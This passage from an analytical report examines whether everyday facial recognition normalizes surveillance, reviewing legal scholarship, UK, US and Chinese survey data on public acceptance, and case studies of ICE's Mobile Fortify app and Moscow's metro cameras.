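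Hartzog and colleagues reply that equilibrium adjustment is impossible under present law, since even strong privacy rules leave people more exposed than before. *Carpenter* shows that "impossible" is too strong. But Kerr's account covers significant changes in police power, and nicks are by definition small. The legal scholars Matthew Tokson and Ari Waldman, whom Hartzog and colleagues cite, observe that judges tend to compare a new technique with the last one they allowed, so each change looks minor. A court might therefore correct a large loss of privacy but miss a long run of nicks. The Fourth Amendment also restrains the government but not private bodies such as a baseball league, so a court could restore the balance for police searches while private galleries kept growing.

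European law relies less on expectations. When the Spanish regulator judged face entry at the football club Osasuna unnecessary, its reasoning did not depend on what fans were used to, so it holds however familiar face scans become. The authors are sceptical of data protection law too, because they think rules on how to process data fairly teach people to see the processing itself as inevitable. That criticism fits the many cases in which an organisation completes the paperwork and carries on, but not cases like Osasuna's, where the regulator ruled against the processing.

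### How one step makes the next easier

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has described how surveillance can expand even if nobody changes their mind about privacy. Suppose a town buys security cameras to deter crime, with support from many residents who oppose face recognition. Some years later, a software upgrade would let the same cameras recognise faces at little extra cost. The low price makes face recognition harder to argue against, so its opponents may lose.

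Hartzog and colleagues use this example to defend their forecast, but it supports the infrastructure argument at least as well, because the town expands its surveillance using cameras it already owns. This makes it harder to prove normalization from a system's history. A stadium that admits fans by face may add payment by face because fans have become more relaxed about the technology or because the existing system makes the addition cheap, and the expansion looks the same from outside in either case.

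One step towards surveillance does not always lead to another. In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down the system that recognised users in photographs and delete their face templates. This came too late for pictures that Clearview had already copied, but a very large company still gave up a feature that its users had lived with for years, which a simple theory of habituation would not predict.

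A law can also interrupt the slide. The EFF, an American digital rights group, credits a 2008 state law with effectively curbing face recognition in that state. Such reversals are consistent with the authors' view that the slide will continue "without a firm backstop", which they want legislators to provide. The dispute is over what the law should forbid. If a complete ban can hold, perhaps a law that permits verification on a person's own device but forbids searches of crowds could hold too.

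### Would people have refused the end result?

Hartzog and colleagues think that if Americans had been offered security cameras and facial surveillance at the same time, they would probably have rejected the combination as too invasive. This is plausible but can't be tested.

Even if convenient uses do lead people to accept surveillance, their acceptance isn't necessarily a mistake. People often resist a technology and later accept it because they have seen that its benefits are real and its dangers smaller than they feared. Chilson and Barkley write in *The Two Faces of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) that face recognition has already proved useful in commerce. A shop worker who has faced fewer violent customers since the cameras arrived has a good reason to change her mind.

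"Everyday Facial Recognition and Its Bearing on AI Surveillance" focuses on how people come to accept surveillance. If they approve of it because it has become familiar, they lack a good reason for their belief, and their approval does not show that the benefits outweigh the harms. Benefits such as speed are also easier to notice than harms such as caution about joining a protest. This is a fair warning against treating popularity as proof. But a belief with a poor origin can still be true, and familiarity could equally explain why people accept harmless technologies, so showing that surveillance is wrong takes a separate moral argument.

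Kaplan offers a standard that doesn't depend on psychology. It is just to impose a risk on other people only if doing so serves a legitimate purpose, no less risky method would achieve that purpose, and the benefit is proportionate to the risk. Face entry at a stadium has a legitimate purpose, since it shortens queues and reduces fraud, but it may not be necessary, because phone tickets achieve most of the same result. Using facial recognition to search for a missing child might meet all three conditions. The conditions don't change as people get used to face scans, which makes them the kind of fixed standard that *Privacy Nicks* argues American law lacks.

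### The case for a ban

Hartzog and Selinger want legislators to ban face recognition altogether, partly because faces differ from other biometrics. In an article excerpted in Stanford CIS's *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*, Hartzog explained that faces are hard to hide and, unlike fingerprints, can be captured by cameras from far away. Governments already hold named photographs of most law-abiding adults, for example on driving licences.

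Consent fails as a safeguard for the reasons Selinger and Hartzog gave in 2019. They expect warrants to fail more slowly, as police carry out more and more individually justified searches using a permanent system of cameras. Any rule that depends on what people find reasonable will weaken as they get used to the technology, but a ban, once in force, does not depend on public feeling in the same way. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog argues that the technology, the psychology of habit and the law each erode obscurity, and that only prohibition can stop all three together.

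In a 2026 essay, the two defended their pessimism as a "soft" form of determinism. They claim that some outcomes become more likely because of what a tool makes easy, what people are like and what organisations stand to gain, not that technology is unstoppable. They ask whether Ryan Calo, a scholar of law and technology, would accept such a prediction and the ban they draw from it. Calo's own view of law offers a way to resist their pessimism. He holds that the purpose of law is to establish expectations, as Hendrix (2025) explains in *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*. If legislators act early, people may grow up expecting that nobody will scan them in public, and habit would then protect obscurity.

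Some critics think banning face recognition is an overreaction. After San Francisco stopped its police from using it in 2019, the policy analyst Adam Thierer suggested that the city might have given in to a "technopanic" (Reason, *Are We Seeing Early Signs of a Facial Recognition Technopanic?*, 2019). Others think a ban is futile. David Scalzo, an early investor in Clearview, told the journalist Kashmir Hill that technology might lead to a dystopian future but "you can't ban it" (Reason, 2024). He had money at stake, and governments do restrict technologies, though usually not completely.

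Bruce Schneier, a security expert, raised a more serious problem with banning face recognition in an essay republished by NCRC, an American coalition for community investment. Organisations can identify people by their phones' signals instead. Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, still write that bans on face recognition and other identification technologies can slow development, and they pair them with limits on data retention and on the most invasive uses of AI.

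A complete ban would also end uses that do little harm, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner or a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo on her passport's chip. Kaplan would instead regulate the technology so that people remain anonymous in public. Hartzog and Selinger would answer that permitted uses keep people accustomed to having their faces scanned, and that the exceptions will grow. Whether they grow depends on how well narrower laws have held up, and on whether people who scan their faces every day become more willing to be watched.

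## What do surveys show about public acceptance?

Most people in England and Wales say they support police use of face recognition. The most careful measurement is the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). In January 2025 the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, invited a random sample of 9,676 people from a standing panel and got usable answers from 3,920. The survey found 64% in favour and 11% against, with a sampling error of just under two percentage points on the 64%. About a quarter took neither side, so opinion is less settled than the six-to-one ratio of support to opposition suggests.

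Support for face recognition depended heavily on trust in the police. It ranged from 81% among people who trust the police completely to 30% among those who don't trust them at all, though only 39% of the latter group were opposed. Survey answers about face recognition partly reflect people's views of the police, so they can change even when the technology doesn't.

Acceptance also varied by place. Most people accepted live facial recognition at airports (81%), during riots (79%) and at large sporting events (68%), but only 38% accepted it at schools and 37% on residential streets. In a high-crime area, 79% thought it always or usually acceptable, compared with 36% in a low-crime area. At protests, 64% accepted it, though Kaplan warns that it lets police list the people who marched.

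### How much depends on the question

The Home Office described four police uses of facial recognition and asked how acceptable each one was. In the most recent use, an officer takes a phone photo of someone they have stopped and searches a police database.

| Police use | Always acceptable | Always or usually | At least sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a suspect after a crime | 36% | 81% | 97% | 1% |
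| Scanning passers-by for vulnerable people | 31% | 65% | 91% | 5% |
| Scanning passers-by for suspects | 24% | 59% | 88% | 8% |
| Identifying someone an officer has stopped | 17% | 50% | 84% | 11% |

Public acceptance of police scanning crowds for suspects could fairly be reported as 88%, 59% or 24%, depending on which answers count as acceptance. The Home Office leads with 88%, which includes the 29% who answered "sometimes". Measured opposition also depends on the question. Of the 306 people who said police should never scan crowds for suspects, 54% then accepted it for murder, and only 30% said no offence could justify it.

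Wording had the same effect in a 2019 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. The Home Office cites its finding that around 70% supported police use in criminal investigations. But the Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology* reports from the same research that only 49% supported it in day-to-day policing, even with safeguards. In a later survey by the institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 91% thought the technology beneficial for policing, which doesn't necessarily mean they wanted it used.

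In February 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 970 adults in England and Wales about a government plan to buy 40 more vans with live facial recognition. According to Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, 64% supported the plan and 17% opposed it. The question mentioned wanted criminals and high-crime areas, both of which raise support. When Ipsos offered a trade-off, 53% would accept less privacy in public if it helped police catch more criminals, 24% put privacy first and 17% did not believe the technology would reduce crime. Ipsos found that 54% would feel safer with a van on their high street, but only 23% of people in the Home Office survey picked feeling personally safer from a list of possible benefits.

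The main survey questions about facial recognition rarely mention that a live search checks everybody. Savanta, a polling company, interviewed 2,316 British adults in March 2024 for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator. About 80% found it acceptable for police to identify suspects with facial recognition. Savanta later explained that the technology has to check everyone against a watchlist, and asked how comfortable people were with that. Between 41% and 51% were comfortable, depending on the place. Part of the drop probably comes from asking about comfort instead of acceptability, and about places instead of crimes. Still, a large share of the 80% seems to have pictured police searching for a suspect without considering that they would be checked too.

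Liberty, a British civil liberties organisation that opposes the current roll-out, has sponsored surveys with a different emphasis. In June 2025, Liberty and King's College London questioned more than 2,000 adults about whom police should put on a watchlist, whether police should announce a deployment, how they should report errors and what might change people's minds. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* describes significant gaps in what people knew about how little regulation there is. In July 2026, Liberty's *Britons say Government getting it wrong on privacy* reported a divided public, with more than four in ten saying that police should use the technology only once specific laws are in place. This is compatible with the Home Office's 64%, because each sponsor asked about the part of public opinion it cared about, and a person can support police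 use and still want a law first.

### Borders, shops, schools and phones

A poll of 2,000 British adults in 2026 compared everyday settings directly. Face Int, a company that sells face recognition, commissioned it from the pollster Opinium, so the choice of questions deserves some suspicion. Tarre (2026), in *UK poll finds strong support for facial recognition*, gives the results:

| Setting | Support |
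|---|---|
| Border control | 81% |
| Police and security forces | 73% |
| Identity checks by banks | 71% |
| Access to secure sites | 70% |
| Unlocking phones and laptops | 67% |
| Security in shops | 54% |
| Schools | 47% |

Independent research supports the figure for borders. Biometric Update's *Brits support police use of biometrics technology but only if it's regulated* reports on a 2024 survey by a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. In the survey, 85% of respondents were comfortable with biometric checks at the British border, and about 60% supported police use in crowds. Most also wanted the law either to regulate each use explicitly or to ban it.

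Face Int's company has also published less favourable numbers. GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* reported on an Opinium poll for the company, possibly the same poll that produced the favourable ones. In it, 57% saw live facial recognition as a step towards a surveillance state, while 54% thought people who had committed no crime had no need to worry about it. At least a tenth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

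People accept facial recognition less on phones than at borders, in policing or at banks, even though the phone is where they most often show their face to a machine. This counts against a simple version of the acceptance argument, in which familiarity breeds acceptance. People seem to judge a use by how serious its purpose is and by whether they already expect an identity check there. This gives some support to the critics who say that people can tell one use from another. It also suggests that a new use would meet least resistance where somebody already asks for a passport or a card.

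### The United States

Americans rank users of facial recognition in a similar way. Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025), a survey of 2,202 registered voters in August 2025, found majority approval for its use by airport security, police, banks, schools and phone makers, but only 37% approval for social media companies. Biometric Update's *Majority of U.S. adults support police facial biometrics use* reported the same pattern in a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, in which 56% trusted police to use face recognition responsibly, 36% trusted technology companies and 18% trusted advertisers.

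Approval looks much weaker when the question is about monitoring. For *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), YouGov asked 1,003 American citizens in June 2026 when their government may use face recognition to monitor people in public. Of these, 9% said always, 52% said only when the person is under investigation for a crime, and 26% said never. The answers about reading a person's emails were almost the same, at 6%, 59% and 26%. So a majority of Americans think suspicion should come first, which rules out scanning a crowd.

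YouGov also found that 43% would support banning police from using face recognition and 35% would oppose a ban. This seems to conflict with Morning Consult's finding ten months earlier that a majority favoured police use. Opinion may have shifted, but the questions and samples differ too much to tell. American respondents were also less willing than British ones to trade privacy for safety: 34% of Americans said they would give up more privacy for less crime and terrorism, and 38% said they would not.

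### A comparison with China

Genia Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel surveyed more than 6,000 internet users in 2019. They reported in *Between Security and Convenience* (2021) that 67% of respondents in China accepted face recognition, compared with 50% in Britain, 48% in the United States and 38% in Germany. People in China also encountered the technology most often, which fits the argument that exposure increases acceptance. But the countries differ in other ways. Chinese state media praise the technology, criticizing the state is riskier in China than in Germany, and some respondents may have given the answer they thought was safe.

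Chinese respondents also had concerns about facial recognition, despite its widespread use. In late 2019, China's Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Centre surveyed more than 6,000 people. About three-quarters wanted the option of proving their identity another way, and around 80% worried that operators might leak their data. Most also thought the technology made public places safer.

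An experiment on China's social credit system, a related government system that scores or blacklists people and companies for their conduct, suggests how much approval in China depends on what people know. Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao told a random group from a sample of 750 Chinese students that the system could be used for repression, and support fell significantly in that group. Telling students that the system kept social order did not raise support, perhaps because they had heard it before.

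### Has acceptance grown?

The acceptance argument is about change, which can only be measured by asking similar people the same question at different times. Ritchie and Gray did this in Britain in 2020 and January 2026, and Morning Consult has done it in the United States. In London, the mayor's policing office (MOPAC) asks residents about live facial recognition in a continuous survey, and its *Public Voice Performance Overview* gives recent results.

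| Survey | Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ritchie and Gray, Britain | Comfortable with police searching for people on watchlists | 79% (2020) | Almost 80% (2026) |
| Ritchie and Gray, Britain | Trust police to use the technology responsibly | 63% (2020) | About 55% (2026) |
| MOPAC, London | Support live facial recognition to identify violent criminals | 84% (year to June 2025) | 77% (year to June 2026) |
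| Morning Consult, US voters | Support face recognition in general | 42% (2019) | 48% (2025) |

The British results show no growth in acceptance over six years in which face recognition spread through phones, banks, airports and shops. Support for particular police uses hardly changed, going from 90% to 89% for criminal investigations and from 86% to 89% for missing persons. Support was already so high in 2020 that it had little room to rise, so these questions could not have detected much normalization among people who already approved. Trust fell, although it had plenty of room to rise.

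Ritchie and Gray surveyed 1,107 people across the United Kingdom in 2020, but their 2026 survey of 1,001 people covered only England and Wales. This change of area can't account for the whole fall in trust in the police, from 63% to 55%. Scotland and Northern Ireland have about 11% of the UK's population, so even if everybody there had trusted the police in 2020, trust in England and Wales would still have been about 58%. On any realistic assumption, the change of area explains very little of the fall. The sampling error on the difference is about four points, so the eight-point fall is probably real.

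London is the most telling case because Londoners have seen a lot of live facial recognition. More than three million faces passed the Metropolitan Police's cameras in 2025, according to a motion recorded in the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026). A MOPAC survey in late 2022 found 80% support for using the technology to identify serious criminals. Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* reported 85% support for several specific uses in early 2025, but support then fell by seven points in a year.

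A police scandal might also explain the drop in support. On 1 October 2025 the BBC broadcast an undercover investigation into officers at Charing Cross police station. MOPAC (2026), which interviews more than 19,000 Londoners a year in their homes, found that trust in the force then fell sharply and stayed low for about 12 weeks. Over the same 12-month periods as in the table, trust fell from 74% to 70%. But a rough calculation suggests that this accounts for only part of the drop. In 2022, support for the technology was about 25 points lower among people who distrusted the force. If 4% of Londoners moved from trust to distrust and changed their view to match, overall support would fall by 0.04 × 25, or one point. The other six points would have to come from something else, such as unease among people who still trust the police, or the growing number of cameras.

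However, the acceptance argument starts from convenient uses, which police cameras are not, and the American trend runs in the opposite direction. Morning Consult surveyed about 2,000 voters each time, so the sampling error on the difference is about three points and the six-point rise is unlikely to be chance. The largest increases came among Republicans, white voters, people in richer households and the young. Morning Consult suggests that many of these people fly often and have encountered face recognition at airport security. Habituation could therefore explain the rise, but so could party politics, since the gap between Republicans and Democrats doubled from 6 to 12 points and a Republican administration was expanding the technology. Two surveys six years apart aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

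Other apparent trends come from surveys with different questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute found 67% opposed to face recognition in schools in 2019. Compared with that result, Face Int's 2026 poll, which found 47% in favour, suggests a large shift in opinion, while the Home Office's finding of 38% in favour of police scanning at schools suggests almost none.

The American travel industry's surveys are also hard to compare. Biometric Update's *Airport biometrics one thing most Americans agree on* reported that 78% of US travellers supported airport security's use of biometrics in 2024, and Prevue Meetings' *Poll* reported 81% support among Americans in 2025. Ipsos' *U.S. Travel Association Biometrics Survey* (2025) gives the later sample as 1,168 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. A three-point difference between samples that may cover different groups is not evidence of a trend.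 Prevue Meetings adds that support was higher when the question spelled out privacy protections.

### Does using it change minds?

People are generally more comfortable with biometrics they know. The ICO found that comfort "generally mirrored familiarity": 73% were comfortable with fingerprint recognition and 65% with face recognition. In focus groups, many participants explained their comfort by mentioning phones and online banking. In *The Language of Biometrics* (2019), Buckley and Nurse surveyed 282 people and found that they mostly understood familiar techniques, such as fingerprint and face recognition, but not newer ones, such as recognising people by their walk. Lai and Rau (2021), who studied how the public perceives different face recognition scenarios, also connect familiarity with acceptance.

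As with the studies that Hartzog and colleagues cite, people may have approved of face recognition before they used it. Something else, such as income, a taste for gadgets or trust in institutions, may lead people both to use it and to approve of it. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations from the possibility that use itself changes minds. A new face recognition lane at a stadium would change opinions of surveillance only if use has that effect.

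The correlation can be misleading, because older people use face recognition less than younger people but are more likely to support police use of it. The reverse would be expected if everyday use made people readier to accept police surveillance. In Savanta's survey, 52% of people aged 55 and over had never used face recognition for any of the purposes listed, compared with 12% of those aged 18 to 34. The Home Office found that people aged 55 and over were the most likely to support police use, while those aged 16 to 34 were more likely than others to oppose it. In MOPAC's 2022 survey, support was eight points above average among people aged 65 and over and six points below average among the youngest.

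This doesn't prove that use makes people hostile. Older people may differ in their trust of the police or their fear of crime, and young people who have never unlocked a phone by face might be even more hostile than those who have. A fairer study would compare users with non-users of the same age, politics and trust in the police. But if daily use does make people more accepting, the effect is evidently too weak to outweigh the other differences between the generations.

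A randomised study could better test whether enrolling in everyday facial recognition changes people's views of surveillance elsewhere. Suppose a baseball club randomly chose half its season-ticket holders and offered them a free ticket for enrolling in its face lane, much as the Tampa Bay Rays did for everyone. Researchers would ask both groups, before the season and again a year or two later, about a use unrelated to the club, such as police scanning a high street. Random selection makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference would come from the offer. If the offer raised enrolment from 10% to 30%, and support for police scanning was 61% among those offered the ticket and 60% among the rest, the estimated effect on fans who enrolled because of the offer would be 1 percentage point ÷ 0.2, or five points. This assumes that the free ticket does not itself increase support for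 police scanning.

Such a study would need about 38,000 fans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, though using the answers from before the season would reduce that number. It would also not detect any change that affects everybody, including fans who use the ordinary gate but see the face lane every week. Researchers could look for that kind of change by comparing cities whose ballparks opened face lanes in different years.

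People may accept surveillance equipment more readily once it is in place. In Police1's *Survey* (2026), 54% of American respondents opposed police cameras that read number plates, yet nearly 60% favoured keeping existing programmes. If everyone answered both questions, at least about one person in seven opposed the cameras but wanted to keep existing ones. People may dislike undoing a decision, or assume that a running programme has proved useful. Number plates are not faces, but if the same holds for face recognition, an operator can gain support by installing it first.

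### Approval, resignation and ignorance

Someone who walks past a face recognition camera without complaint may approve of it, dislike it but see no way to avoid it, or not know it is there. The Home Office asked people whether they would still enter an area if they knew police were using live facial recognition there, and 67% said it would make no difference. That group must include both people who approve of the technology and people who are resigned to it.

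Ignorance is the easiest of the three to measure, and it is widespread. Only 25% of the Home Office's respondents had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use, and 11% had never heard of it. In Ritchie and Gray's 2026 survey, only about 10% felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when police use the technology, though that was still up from 2020, when many people in their British focus groups thought it was science fiction. Monash University's *New survey finds only a quarter of Australians understand facial recognition technology* reports a similar result from a 2024 survey of 2,006 adults. Support among people who know this little may fall once they hear a detailed explanation, as Savanta's results suggest, but it could also grow if the explanation included strict limits.

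The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI, collected answers about facial recognition scans from hundreds of travellers at 91 American airports. Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025) reports that 74% did not know they could refuse the scan, and the Algorithmic Justice League reports that 99% said no officer had told them they could. People with a complaint are more likely to fill in a campaign group's form, so these figures probably overstate the problem among travellers in general, but they still weaken any claim that passengers who comply have agreed to be scanned.

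Measuring resignation requires two questions, one about what people want and one about what they expect. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper asked both in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), a survey of 1,506 Americans about online marketing. They classified 58% of respondents as resigned, meaning that these people wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little.

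In YouGov's 2026 survey, 57% of Americans believed that their government was already monitoring citizens' faces in public, including 32% who thought it was monitoring their own. Only 9% thought such monitoring was always acceptable. At least 48% therefore expected it without approving of it unconditionally, although many of them would accept it for suspects. The argument that Hartzog and colleagues make about the courts depends only on people expecting monitoring, whether or not they approve of it.

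### What people say and what they do

Far more people object to face recognition when surveyed than refuse it in practice. In Savanta's survey, 31% agreed they would avoid an event that used it. The Home Office asked about its use in a public area and found that 4% would stay away completely, while 17% would consider avoiding the area or spend less time there. But at American airports and borders, fewer than three in a thousand travellers declined a scan in each of the government's counts.

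At stadiums, by contrast, more people say they are comfortable with biometric entry than use it. Savanta found that 51% of British respondents would be comfortable using biometrics to enter an entertainment venue, but only a little over a tenth of the Cleveland Browns' crowd entered by face in 2023, even though anyone who enrolled could use the lane. Comparing British opinions with American behaviour is imperfect, but the difference is too large for nationality alone to explain.

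Both gaps make sense if most people do whatever takes no effort, which means accepting the scan at an airport and using an ordinary ticket at a stadium. Wicket's 82% enrolment at a technology conference, where the offer was part of registration, also fits this explanation. IATA (2025), the airlines' trade association, reports from its yearly passenger survey that biometric use at airports is growing. Some of that growth may reflect enthusiasm, but making face scans the default would produce the same rise even if passengers' opinions had not changed.

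## When have entry and identity systems been turned to surveillance?

If the infrastructure argument is right, agencies should be reusing the equipment and photographs of everyday systems. The best documented case is Mobile Fortify, a phone app for identifying people in the street. Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, photograph a person, and the app sends the picture to the matching service that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) built for travellers. The news site 404 Media revealed the app on 26 June 2025. According to a timeline by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, ICE had told its deportation officers, in an email that was leaked, to use the app on people whose identity they did not know.

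### From the departure gate to the street

ICE and CBP described the app in a February 2025 Privacy Threshold Analysis, an internal form that their parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses to decide whether a new tool needs a full privacy review. 404 Media obtained the form through a freedom of information request and quotes it at length in *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*.

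An officer photographs someone, who may be ICE's target or only a companion. The phone attaches the location and sends the picture to CBP's Traveler Verification Service. At a departure gate, a passenger list limits the search to one flight, but on the street the app has to search a much larger collection of photos. If it finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingertips, and the app searches for the prints in IDENT, the department's central biometric database. A match can bring up the person's name, date of birth, nationality, possible citizenship or visa status, family relationships and any deportation order.

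It is unclear whose details the app shows. ICE and CBP wrote that it would compare people with a "Fortify the Border Hotlist" and return nothing further about anyone not on it. Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrants' rights group, notes in *Mobile Fortify* that the agencies did not define the list. The group adds that the app has reportedly identified someone to agents as a US citizen, which suggests that it returns details about more people than ICE wants to deport.

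People scanned in the street have fewer rights than passengers. An American citizen at a departure gate may ask for a manual check, and CBP deletes her new photograph within 12 hours. For street scans, "ICE does not provide the opportunity for individuals to decline or consent", and officers give no privacy notice. CBP keeps every photograph and fingerprint from these scans for 15 years, even when there is no match. The agencies accepted that officers would scan citizens and permanent residents, because an officer doesn't initially know a stranger's citizenship.

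ICE began using the service in this way about eight years after CBP introduced it at airports. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* explains that the agencies cited existing immigration statutes, which authorise officers to verify identity but were written before phones could search for a face. The agencies' privacy officers found that the app required a full public assessment. ICE relied instead on a 2019 assessment of another database, whose biometric section covers people already known to ICE. In a coalition letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), campaigners objected that ICE had never assessed the app itself.

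### What the published numbers count

Reports about the app give database sizes from 200 million to 1.2 billion, but these figures count different things. The lowest comes from an ICE memo quoted in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, and the highest from Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

| Figure | What it counts |
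|---|---|
| Over 200 million | DHS and State Department records that the app searches by face, according to ICE's memo |
| Over 250 million | DHS records and State Department visa records that a version for local police would search |
| 270 million | Apparently the people with a record in IDENT, which holds fingerprints and irises as well as faces |
| Over 1.2 billion | Face images in the government biometric databases that the app draws on |

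A frequent traveller can have a passport picture and a new photograph from every border crossing, so there are far more images than people. If the 1.2 billion images belonged to 270 million people, each person would have between four and five on average. These figures don't show how many faces one search covers, because a search limited to the hotlist would cover fewer faces than any of them.

Just Futures Law lists passports, visa applications, border crossings and the trusted traveller schemes PreCheck and Global Entry among the likely sources of the photographs. Most people in these records dealt with the government openly, while someone who crossed the border unseen and never met an official may have no photograph to match. The app should therefore work best on people who followed the procedures, including citizens who joined a scheme to spend less time queuing at airports. The use of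 those schemes' photographs is the part of this case closest to what the infrastructure argument predicts about convenience.

### Wrong names

By February 2026 ICE had used the app 100,000 times, according to a WIRED investigation that the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises. 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026) gives a later count of more than 200,000, based on accounts from people who heard ICE official Matthew Elliston speak at a conference. Both figures count uses, so one person may be counted more than once.

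During a raid in Oregon in 2025, officers scanned a detained woman with ICE's facial recognition app, which returned two different names, both wrong. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports this, citing a CBP official's testimony. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told him that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate if the app identified its holder as a foreigner. The Oregon case refutes the claim that a match is definitive, though one case can't provide an error rate.

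The size of the gallery makes some false matches likely. With good photographs, the leading algorithms can keep the false match rate to about one in four billion comparisons. At that rate, a person with no picture in a gallery of 200 million would have about a 5% chance of matching a stranger. Photographs taken hurriedly on the street are worse than those in NIST's tests. ICE could use a stricter threshold, but the app would then miss more people who are in the gallery.

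Under a 2023 directive, DHS used to bar its officers from taking enforcement action on a face match alone. WIRED found that the department approved Mobile Fortify after removing department-wide limits on face recognition and dismantling its central privacy reviews. DHS still listed an independent review, continuing monitoring and an appeal process as unfinished after the app was in use, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*.

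### Protesters and observers

Bloomberg reported that agents have also used the app's databases while detaining American protesters. Just Futures Law cites accounts of agents telling protesters that their faces would go into a database, and of people losing their PreCheck membership shortly after a scan. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove that the scan was the reason.

A lawsuit in Maine has revealed more about what happens to people who watch immigration officers at work. ICE sent teams to the state in January 2026, and residents who had observed or filmed them sued. The government told the court that the case concerned "a few officers" whose empty threats violated policy. The judge denied emergency relief, and the two sides then exchanged documents and questioned witnesses.

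On 2 October 2026 the residents asked again for a court order, in Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026). They allege that agents routinely photographed observers' faces and number plates, opened investigative records about them and drove to their homes to intimidate them. When one team reported what it was doing with some observers, the command centre allegedly answered, "Take em home." One agent warned a plaintiff, Carlyn Williams, that she might go on a domestic terrorism watchlist, then created a record about her. The plaintiffs say that this record has led border officers to detain her and her spouse. Williams and her spouse have both stopped observing.

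These are one side's allegations, though they draw on testimony from the government's own witnesses. They concern photographs and case files in general, so they don't establish that agents ran the plaintiffs' faces through Mobile Fortify. WIRED, quoted in Political Wire's *ICE Has Been Dumping Protester Photos Into a Database* (2026), reported that agents stored information about observers in a database built by the data analysis company Palantir. If the allegations are right, officers can now use border photographs to identify people in the street, and the records they make there can lead to those people being detained when they next cross the border.

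### A version for local police

CBP has also developed a version for local police. Under section 287(g) of US immigration law, ICE can give state and local officers some of its powers, and 404 Media counted 1,220 participating agencies in June 2026. The app would show their officers much less than it shows ICE agents. They would see either an instruction not to detain the person on ICE's behalf or a reference code for contacting ICE.

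This keeps personal details off local officers' phones, but Biometric Update reports that CBP would still store every photograph and its location for 15 years. A driver stopped by a sheriff's deputy could therefore end up in a federal database without meeting a federal officer.

It is unclear whether any local police force uses the app. CBP released an app called Mobile Identify in November 2025, but it soon disappeared from Google's app store. 404 Media believes the newly disclosed version is the same app under another name, but could not establish when or whether ICE would issue it. Michigan Public ran the headline *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026), but the article describes that access as planned.

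### The government's case, and who has challenged it

Officials mainly justify the app by its speed. They wrote in the privacy form that identifying targets with the app would take less time and effort than manual checks. They also linked it to President Trump's executive order of 20 January 2025 on immigration enforcement. In the department's list of AI systems, reproduced by DHS AI Explorer, the expected benefits include supporting authorised investigations and protecting victims.

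A quick check can benefit the person too. An officer who has lawfully stopped someone without papers might otherwise hold her for hours while colleagues take her fingerprints at an office. With a correct match, the officer could release a citizen within a minute. But this safeguards her only if officers believe her documents over the app when the app is wrong. Because a check takes seconds, officers can also run it on passers-by whom they would never have taken to an office.

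Nine Democratic senators asked ICE in September 2025 to stop using the app, and Chicago and Illinois sued DHS over it in January 2026. Six Democratic members of Congress proposed a bill to restrict the app and abolish the local version. Cuffari (2026), the DHS inspector general, told senators in February that an audit would address several of their questions. On 10 February, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, The Hill reported that the homeland security secretary had requested a list of all Cuffari's continuing investigations. ICE's reported use of the app still doubled between February and June.

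### Moscow's metro

Moscow used face recognition for surveillance before it used it for metro payments. The city began using it on security cameras in 2017 and extended it across a much larger network in 2020. Metro passengers have been able to pay with their faces, through a service called Face Pay, since October 2021.

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and arrested him at a metro station a week later. A court fined him for failing to give notice of a demonstration. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police had used face recognition, which the Russian government did not deny. It ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Russian law allowed police to process biometric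 data in connection with almost any court case.

In a 2023 investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police also stopped people in the metro before they had joined any protest and released them hours later. In 2020 the city used its cameras to catch people breaking quarantine, and in 2022 Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities were using the cameras to find men avoiding conscription.

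In Moscow, one kind of surveillance has so far expanded into another. Within about two years, the police reused cameras and software that the city had presented as protection against crime, and they didn't need Face Pay to do it. Face Pay may still matter later, because it links a face to a bank card and gives passengers a reason to look straight into a camera.

### British passport photographs

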